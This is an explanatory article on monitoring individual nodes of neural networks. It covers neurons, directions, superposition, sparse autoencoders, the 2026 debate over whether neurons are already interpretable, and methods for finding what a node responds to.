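# Monitoring individual nodes of a neural network: how to read what a model perceives, and why higher-level nodes are hard to read

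## What a node is, and what it means for a network to perceive something

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, through a long series of small calculations. Engineers choose how the calculations are arranged. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers used in them, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what any intermediate step is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards by recording intermediate values while the network runs and comparing them across inputs. A node is any quantity inside the network that a researcher can record as a single number for each input.

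### Nodes and layers

The simplest kind of node is a neuron, a unit that the architecture itself defines. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

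Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, compute the activation of a neuron with three inputs and no bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which sum to 0.666. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the neuron's activation on this input is 0.666. With these weights, the activation depends mostly on the third input and very little on the second, so interpreting 0.666 requires knowing what the third input represents.

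Two more neurons in the same example receive the same inputs but have their own weights. One outputs 1.57, and the other outputs zero because its sum is negative, about −3. The three neurons make up a layer, and the list of their values (0.67, 1.57, 0.00) is the layer's activation, which is the input to the next layer. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing. Researchers also form weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, called directions, and treat each one as a node in its own right.

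Networks for images are usually convolutional, a design that needs fewer weights. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same set of weights at every position in the image. One set of weights therefore produces a grid of values, called a channel, that shows where in the image its pattern occurs. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" for the whole channel and others for a single position in it. Either can serve as a node, as long as a channel's values are reduced to one number, such as the highest value in the grid.

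The region of the input that can affect a node is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width in a network with a single path from input to output. If k is the width of the patch that each layer takes in and s is the stride, the number of positions the patch moves at each step, then

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

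With patches three wide and strides of two, the formula gives the most pixels across that a node can depend on as 3 in the first layer, 7 in the second, 15 in the third and 63 in the fifth. The weights determine which of those pixels affect the node.

Nearly all language models use a different layout, the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers that it updates for each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Some layers contain ordinary neurons, which work on one position at a time, and others contain attention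 heads, which copy information from one position to another.

Attention in these models can reach any earlier token, so the receptive field of a node after the first attention layer is already all of the preceding text. Unlike in an image network, the field doesn't widen from layer to layer, and its width doesn't indicate how complex the node is.

The stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the entire stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the model does. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, which makes them an odd thing to monitor. Researchers who study the stream mostly look at directions in it instead.

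### From edges to objects, and from phrases to topics

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pairs each neuron in a trained image network with a picture of what it responds to. Given a photograph of a Labrador, the network responds to very simple combinations of edges in its early layers, then to textures and three-dimensional structure, and in deeper layers to ears, snouts, heads and legs. In one case, a neuron for floppy ears becomes active and raises the probability that the network gives to "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Without the pictures, the raw record would show only that neuron 538 had a smallish value.

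Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, followed the assembly more closely in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In a fairly early layer they found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at a different angle, and together they cover the full circle. The strong weights from simpler curve neurons to each of these neurons are arranged in the shape of the curve it detects. Later layers combine curves into circles and spirals, and still later layers combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head.

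In text, for example, the sentence "Load the data before you draw the plot" could appear in an email to a colleague or in a comment in a Python file. An early node that responds to the words "the data" should have about the same value in both places. A later node that responds to Python code should be high in the file and low in the email, even though the words are the same. This example is only an illustration, but both kinds of node exist. Feucht and Bau summarise a search through the neurons of language models by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found early neurons that respond to particular short runs of tokens and middle-layer neurons that respond to contexts such as Python code.

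A sensory-level node is close to the input, and its value depends on simple properties of a small part of that input. A higher-level node is many layers away and depends on combinations of lower-level nodes. There is no sharp line between the two, and the pattern does not always hold. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) looked for neurons tied to medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, and found the best examples in the first, middle and last layers. This may be because of the tabular data rather than a general property of networks. A hospital record already has blood pressure and medical history in separate columns, so the network has much less to build up from scratch than it would with pixels.

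### Single cells in brains

The practice of asking what a single unit responds to came from physiology. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel put fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and recorded one cell at a time while they moved patterns across a screen. Many cells responded to a bar or an edge at one particular angle in one small part of the visual field, and stopped responding when the bar turned. Cells further along the visual pathway respond to more complicated patterns. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from macaque monkeys to produce descriptions such as "oriented edges" for cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and combinations of form, colour and texture for cells in V4, a later area.

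The end point of this progression is a cell that responds to one person, however she appears. Neuroscientists called this hypothetical cell the grandmother cell, and for a long time the idea was partly a joke. Then in 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. As Feucht and Bau recount, one cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to her written name, but not to other famous actors. The idea's modern nickname, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", comes from another such cell.

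Many neuroscientists dispute the interpretation, as Robohub's *Peering into neural networks* notes, and Gabriel Kreiman, one of the 2005 team, has since come to doubt this line of work. One problem is that a patient can look at only so many pictures, so a cell that responded to just one actress in the set might also have responded to many things that weren't shown. Lad and colleagues also see a bias in the other direction. With a few hundred or a few thousand images, an experimenter may never show the one a cell responds to best, and may wrongly conclude that a cell with a clear preference is unintelligible.

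They got around this by training a network to imitate each recorded cell and then screening 1.2 million images on the imitation. A language model turned the images with the most extreme predicted responses into a short description, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. For 96.1% of the V4 cells, those pictures produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images did. These responses came from the imitation, so the result depends on how accurately it matches the real cell.

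According to a University of Oxford seminar abstract, the argument over single cells is hard to settle because nobody can monitor every neuron in a brain, whereas researchers can examine every neuron in an artificial network. They can run a million images through the network, record every node on each one, and get an identical result when they run the same image again the next day. They can also alter a node and rerun the input, as Morcos and Barrett (2018) did in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* by removing neurons.

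### Three things that "the model perceives X" can mean

Someone who can record every node still has to work out what the recordings mean. The term "representation" is little help, because in machine learning it covers any intermediate activation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a stricter sense and uses an imaginary case to show why. In it, a language model called BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This is a reading, a claim about what some activity inside the network stands for, and the researcher might mean three different things by it.

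The researcher might mean that *a node responds to X*. For example, a node takes high values on verbs and low values on other words, and its value was high on "waltzes". The evidence for this is a comparison over many inputs, with and without X, that should show how closely and how exclusively the node's value follows X. Knauer and colleagues measure the first as saliency, the statistical dependence between the node's values and the presence of a concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure the second as selectivity, that concept's share of the node's total saliency over all the concepts on a list. Selectivity depends on that list, so a node that looks specialized when tested against five concepts may not when tested against five hundred. Similarly, a node that seems to respond only to cats may turn out to be polysemantic and respond to the fronts of cars as well. Concepts that tend to occur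 together, such as dogs and fur, are a harder problem, because only inputs that contain one without the other can show which the node responds to.

A weaker claim is that *X is recoverable from the activations*. Here no single node need track verbs at all, so long as the layer as a whole contains enough to tell a verb from a noun. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict X from the activations and then faces inputs it has not met before. In the language of information theory, the activations Y carry information about X when

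I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

is greater than zero, where H(X) is the uncertainty about X at the outset and H(X|Y) the uncertainty left once Y is known.

That is a very low bar, as a short argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows. Computing something from a sentence cannot add information about the sentence. If different sentences also produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text. A sufficiently powerful probe will therefore succeed on either. Its success may show only that the property was in the sentence, which was already known, and that the probe has learned some grammar. Neuroscientists have debated the same issue. *Decoding the Brain* rejects the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it", and *Neural representation of phonological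 wordform in temporal cortex* reserves the word "representation" for information that also influences later processing.

When most people explain a network's mistake, they mean that the network *uses X* to produce its output. To test this claim, the researcher has to intervene. For example, if BERT rejects a sentence because it doesn't register "waltzes" as a noun, then changing its activations so that it does, while leaving everything else the same, should make it accept the sentence. If BERT still rejects it, the explanation was wrong, however well the probe performed. In a real case that Feucht and Bau describe, switching off one "snow" unit in a scene-classification network cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

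Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to explain the difference between carrying information and using it. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A traveller who navigates by it uses only the information about the streets, and someone who only mops up spilt milk with it uses neither. Philosophers disagree about what else representation requires. Harding requires that an activation be able to misrepresent X, because misrepresentation explains errors like the one about the waltz. Yetman thinks this is too strict, since a driver who keeps to the highways will do just as well with a map that gets all the other streets wrong. Both agree that the information has to make a difference to what the system does, which is the most important point for monitoring.

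If a node responds to X, then X can be recovered to some degree by reading that node. If the network uses X, then X must be recoverable from somewhere inside it. But a node can respond reliably to X, making X recoverable, even if nothing later in the network uses it. The network can also use X when no single node responds to it, if the information is spread across a layer.

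## Choosing which nodes to record

Copying a node's value out of a running network takes only a few lines of code. Neural network libraries such as PyTorch let researchers attach a function called a hook to any layer. Whenever the layer finishes its calculation, the library calls the hook and passes it the layer's output. The hook saves a copy, and the forward pass (the run from input to output) continues as before. A hook can also change the output before the next layer receives it. Researchers use this to switch off a neuron and see what depends on it.

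Attaching a hook requires access to the network itself. Someone who uses a chatbot through a company's website receives only text, so they can't attach one. Outside researchers therefore mostly work on models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

The recorded value depends on exactly where the hook is placed. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the nodes of language models, lists a "hook point" for each node. One of its pages lists blocks.8.hook_resid_pre, the residual stream of GPT-2 Small just before the block of layers numbered 8. For a neuron, the researcher has to choose whether to record the value before or after the nonlinear function. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is −3, its value is −3 before the function and 0 after it.

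Many recent language models, including Llama and Qwen, have a kind of neuron that computes two weighted sums, g and u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The sum g acts as a gate, because the product stays close to zero when g is well below zero. When the gate is open, the neuron can take large positive or negative values, depending on the sign of u. Researchers call these two ends poles, and they may correspond to quite different inputs. Saving only the neuron's highest values misses the negative pole.

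### How much to save

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Recording every neuron at two bytes per value takes about 614 kB per token, or about 614 GB for a million tokens, the length of seven or eight novels. These figures leave out the residual stream and the attention heads, and GPT-2 XL is small by current standards.

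Most projects save much less. If they keep only the twenty highest values of each neuron, plus four bytes for each value's position in the text, the file for the whole network is 37 MB no matter how much text they run. They might instead record one layer, only the last token of each text, or a histogram of each node's values. The page on Neuronpedia covers 49,152 nodes at one hook point and uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A complete record of those values at four bytes each would be about 618 GB, far more than it takes to display some examples and a chart.

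Researchers can also save only the text and rerun the model on it later to recover the values of any node, since a rerun reproduces the same values. This takes less storage but more computing time.

A list of top examples shows only what activates a node most strongly. A neuron whose top twenty examples are all cats may usually activate at moderate values, in response to something else. Taking a random sample from the rest of the range requires little extra work and shows whether this is happening. One of the main later disputes about neurons was how much these moderate values matter.

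### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons are the natural place to start. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so each one is a distinct unit of the computation. Anyone who downloads the same weights can look up the same neuron. Researchers can also record neurons without training anything or deciding in advance what to look for.

However, many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In the best-known case, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Someone using that neuron to find cats in a photo collection would also get pictures of car parks. Other image networks have neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. In 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues examined neurons in a small language model and found an average of 3.6 recognisable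 patterns per neuron.

An older result had already raised doubts about whether neurons are special. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and his colleagues collected the images that gave a neuron its highest values, then did the same for a direction with randomly chosen weights. In both cases the images seemed to have something in common, such as a shape or a type of animal, and the neurons looked no more meaningful than the random directions.

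This result may mean that the information in a layer is spread out, so that a neuron is just one direction among many. Or the test may have been too easy, because people are good at finding a theme in almost any small set of pictures. That second possibility is a reason for caution about any reading that rests on top examples alone, including some more recent ones.

### Directions

A direction can register something that no single neuron does, because its value is a weighted sum over a whole layer. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains how to find one in an imaginary network with three neurons. The researcher runs many inputs about cats and uses the neurons' average activations, 0.8, 0 and 0.35, as the weights. A new input with activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 then scores 0.86, while one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 scores about 0.19, so the first is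 much more likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers also subtract the average activations for inputs that aren't about cats, because otherwise the direction may mostly reflect what the neurons do on any input.

The main drawback of this method is that it finds only what the researcher asks about, and it needs examples. It also picks up whatever often appears with cats in those examples, such as sofas.

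Finding principal components doesn't require examples of a chosen concept. The researcher records activations on a large set of inputs and computes the direction along which they vary most, then the direction that varies most at right angles to the first, and so on. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The most important components accounted for more of what the network did than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. This is good evidence for AlexNet but weaker evidence for newer networks, whose designs differ a great deal.

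Directions are the only sensible thing to record in the residual stream, because of the rotation argument from Elhage and colleagues.

### Superposition

A layer with 1,000 neurons has at most 1,000 principal components. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why that might be too few. If each of 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the network could register at most 1,000 concepts, and recognising dogs alone takes many. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks avoid this limit by storing more features than they have nodes, in overlapping directions.

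Suppose a layer has only two nodes and has to store three things: cats, cars and bread. Each one gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure how much "cat" an activation contains by multiplying it by the cat arrow, number by number, and adding up the results. A photograph of a cat produces the activation (1, 0), which gives a cat reading of 1. The car and bread readings are both −0.5, because any two arrows overlap by the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU then changes the negative readings to 0, giving the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

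If the photograph contains a cat and a car, the activation is the sum of their arrows, (0.5, 0.87). After the ReLU, the readings are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and 0 for bread, so the layer still detects both objects, but at half strength. If all three appear, the arrows cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an empty photograph. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts it stores rarely occur together. This is a fair assumption for most concepts, because any one photograph or paragraph contains very few of them.

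The first of the two nodes activates strongly for cats and equally weakly for cars and bread. The second activates strongly for cars, weakly for bread and not at all for cats. Neither node matches a single concept, although the layer's overall pattern of activation is different for each of the three.

Adding more arrows makes errors more likely. With five arrows, each is 72 degrees from its neighbours and has a positive overlap of 0.31 with them, which a ReLU doesn't remove. In the five-concept example in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, "dog" and "heart" together might be read as "apple". Wide layers have room for far more arrows, because the number that fit within a given overlap limit grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

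Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, a layer with two nodes could store only two features, one along (0.7, 0.7) and the other along (0.7, −0.7). Both nodes would respond to both features, even though the layer has no more features than nodes and so no superposition. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features completely.

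### Learned features

If superposition is the right explanation, the researcher needs to find the arrows without knowing in advance what they stand for. This is what a sparse autoencoder tries to do. It is a small second network that takes a layer's activations x and computes a long list of values f₁, f₂ and so on, usually many more than the layer has nodes. It then tries to rebuild x by giving each value its own direction d and adding them all up:

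x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the directions to make the following quantity small, where all the f values are zero or above:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the f values to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. In the example above, a photograph of a car has the activation (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has found the car arrow can rebuild this with one value of 1. If it uses the axes instead, it needs two values, 0.5 and 0.87, and the penalty applies to their sum, 1.37. Over many inputs, the penalty favours the original arrows. Each direction that the autoencoder finds is a learned feature, and its f value is the number to record.

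The page on Neuronpedia covers a real model with 49,152 features learned from a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, or 64 features per coordinate. Another language model labeled one of these features "references to cars or automotive content". The coordinate that contributes most to it makes up 0.7% of its total weight, so nobody would have found the feature by looking at coordinates one at a time.

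Some of the best evidence for the method comes from image networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into learned features that were each closer to having one meaning. Tests with human viewers have also favoured learned features over neurons.

Results on language models have been more disappointing. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams working on the same model found different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on apparently unrelated text. On practical tasks such as lie detection, learned features generally did no better than simpler methods. Even when the features look good, the researcher has to train a second model, and the rebuilt activations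 never exactly match the originals, so the features miss some of the layer's activity. Sparse autoencoders can also get respectable scores on networks with random weights, so it is unclear what those scores measure.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped popularise superposition, argues that the idea was largely a mistake. He says that researchers misread its most famous examples and that neurons are a good place to study a network. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented the cat and car neuron, and started the 2023 OpenAI project that tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

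He says the cat and car neuron responds to V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the same neuron responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its value. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the essay was revised on 30 October and now says the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape underlying both.

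This account is plausible, and we would expect images like the flames and pool tables if it were true. But Cammarata reached it by looking at a grid of top images until a theme occurred to him, and the 2013 experiment showed how easily people find themes even for random directions. A stronger test would be to show the network plain drawings of Vs, along with cats whose faces don't form one. Even if the neuron does have a single meaning, V shapes, someone monitoring the network still couldn't use it to distinguish a cat from a car.

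Cammarata also revisits a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car neuron in one layer seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons for a later layer to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. This point is more serious than the V shape because it concerns what the network does with the information, and other researchers can check it in the weights.

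The essay replaces superposition with "recursive generalization", the idea that a neuron picks up new responses related to its existing ones. In Cammarata's example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them.

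If superposition is the explanation, a network could combine concepts in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings tells you next to nothing about the others. If recursive generalization is the explanation, the meanings should be related, and a researcher who follows the neuron through training should see each new meaning develop from an old one. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and reports finding this even in the least legible neurons he could pick. The weakness of this account is that "related" is a loose term, since a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. Someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would be surprised to see it respond to "do it yourself".

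Cammarata blames the bad reputation of neurons on flawed network designs and weak tools. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with a more modern design but the same size and data, and he judges 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easy to interpret. He repeated this with networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

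There was already some evidence that a network's design affects how readable its neurons are. In 2022 Anthropic changed the nonlinear function in a language model, and the share of neurons for which a person could quickly suggest a meaning rose from 35% to 60%. Anthropic also warned that the change might have made other features harder to find. A count of readable neurons can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure the information missing from those neurons.

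### Why the percentages don't compare

The 2023 project interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of that model's neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. In his essay, he puts the figure at about 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Figure | Model | What was counted | What it took to count as a success |
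|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short description by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's values |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron had one main meaning, in the judgement of Cammarata working with AI tools |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | The pole had one main job, often with small related offshoots |

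The figures differ because the standard changed. In 2023, a description had to account for the neuron's values across its range, including the weak ones. A neuron with one obvious main meaning can fail that test because its weak activations are messy or because GPT-4 wrote a poor description. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, since 500 neurons are enough to estimate a share of 70% to within about four percentage points. Anthropic's 2022 figure of 35% used another standard and is also far above 1.7%, even though it predates the better tools.

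The figure for Qwen3-32B also counts each pole of a neuron separately. A neuron that responds to one thing at its positive pole and another at its negative pole therefore counts as two successes, although someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of passing, both would pass in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would respond to two different things.

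Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He classifies about 7% of the other poles in Qwen3-32B as having two related functions and 2 to 4% as not yet understood, and says the split depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general. He doesn't think a single score is very important and included one because early readers wanted a number.

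He also calls the essay a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, is an interpretability company that was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The company has an obvious interest in the claim that people can understand neural networks, but no obvious interest in favoring neurons over learned features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented a tool built on learned features, and the company retired that tool in February 2026.

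### What other researchers made of it

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines "single meaning" too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Leo Gao, whose research includes large sparse autoencoders, seems to have reacted similarly. Evžen Wybitul, who followed the discussion online, listed him among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was "fine" while people outside the field celebrated it.

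In November Goodfire published the technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which partly answers the complaint about definitions. For neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later ones use its output, and grouped these pathways into "modes", instead of relying on whether the neuron's inputs look alike. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

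Their descriptions of neurons could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. A description as broad as "vehicles" might do well on it even for a neuron that responds only to buses.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons output rather than what activates them. A neuron in a transformer always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has one simple function. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in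 about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result measures something different from the 90% figure, so it isn't a replication, but it suggests that neurons seemed hard to interpret partly because researchers looked only at what activates them.

The argument about weak activations has progressed further because their effect is easier to measure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If that holds generally, the strong activations account for most of a model's performance, and someone monitoring it can ignore the others.

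inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest had to keep 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises, from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. There is also a catch in the original result, which leaves out a group of neurons that is active on every token. If they count too, the model that Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

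These results suggest that recording only the strongest neurons saves a modest amount of storage. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so a full record takes about 2.7 MB per token. A record of the 286,000 strongest, with four extra bytes each to identify the neuron, still takes about 1.7 MB. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, there would be 286,000 descriptions to read for each token. The results don't show whether the descriptions are right. inneratom-ai has announced a test of the 90% claim but had not published it by the end of November 2026. Neither the post nor Goodfire's work has been peer reviewed.

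Nanda's other objection is about completeness. A combination of two neurons can carry information that neither has alone, which is what led people to directions in the first place. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related worry. Monitoring is meant to catch unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe there.

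Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had reached a more favourable view of neurons a year before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons allow as sparse a description of a model's computations as learned features do. This finding removes one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder first, and it doesn't depend on judging what counts as one meaning. Overall, the evidence supports trying neurons before anything more elaborate, but it doesn't yet show that nine out of ten neurons have a single meaning in a sense a sceptic would accept.

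### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether the researcher already knows what to look for. If they do, and have labelled examples of it, a direction is usually best. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

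Neurons are a good place to start when there are no labelled examples or no clear idea of what might turn up. It helps to record each neuron's strongest positive and negative values, along with a random sample of its values. It also helps to look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream, since either can be misleading on its own.

Learned features are worth the extra work if the neurons still make no sense after that, or if only the residual stream is available and there are no examples from which to compute a direction. When using learned features, it is also useful to record how much of each activation the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, because if that error is large on the inputs of interest, the features may be missing what the researcher wants to find.

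## Finding out what makes a node respond

To find out what a node responds to, a researcher runs a large dataset through the network, records the node's value on each input and sorts the inputs from highest to lowest value. The inputs at the top of the list are the node's top-activating examples. If they are all photographs of snow, "snow" is the first guess. The researcher then looks at inputs from further down the list, changes the guess if those inputs don't fit, and writes a short description.

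The top inputs depend on how the researcher ranks them. For a channel in an image network, ranking by the highest value in the grid favours pictures with one very good instance of the pattern, while ranking by the average favours pictures that are full of it. In text, the researcher marks the token where the node was active and reads the text before it, since later text can't affect the node's activity at that token in models such as GPT-2 and Llama.

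### How far down the list to look

Many methods examine only the top 15 or 100 examples. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect such a short list covers. They set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%.

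A photograph in the top 100 still matters about eight times as much as an average one. The figures may also exaggerate the importance of the rest, because they add up the size of every change, whether removing the channel helped or hurt. If a channel's low values were just noise, they would still change the output slightly on thousands of photographs, and all those changes would count toward the total. In an experiment by Tigges and colleagues, a language model got only slightly worse without its weak activations, which suggests that they matter little.

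Mid-range activations are worth checking before writing a node's description, because a node can respond to different things at different levels. In ResNet-50, channel 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower values it responds to dog-like animals. Channel 140 responds to birds at every level, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its whole range of values. Channel 136 might get a large weight for snow and a smaller one for dogs. A second model estimates how likely each concept is to be in a picture, and the weighted sum then predicts the neuron's value. The researchers replaced the real values with these predictions and scored how well the network's output was preserved. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

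### Matching a node to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted pixels instead of having a researcher judge by eye what a node responds to. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had already outlined objects, parts and materials. It also has labels for colours, textures and whole scenes, covering nearly 1,200 concepts in total.

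For each channel, the method finds a threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's values exceed across the whole collection. It enlarges each grid of values to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above the threshold as the node's region. It then compares that region with the region that people labelled for each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

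Suppose that in one image a node's region has 500 pixels, the region labelled "lamp" has 800, and they share 300. Together they cover 500 + 800 − 300 = 1,000 pixels, so the score is 300/1,000 = 0.3. The full method adds up the shared pixels and the covered pixels over all the relevant images before dividing. The concept with the highest score becomes the node's label if that score is above 0.04.

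That is a low bar. In the lamp example, 50 shared pixels would give a score of 50/1,250 = 0.04, although nine tenths of the node's region would then lie outside any lamp. But a much higher bar would exclude common concepts. The activation threshold limits the node's region to about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers 10% of them, such as sky, can't score much above 0.05 even if every active pixel falls on it.

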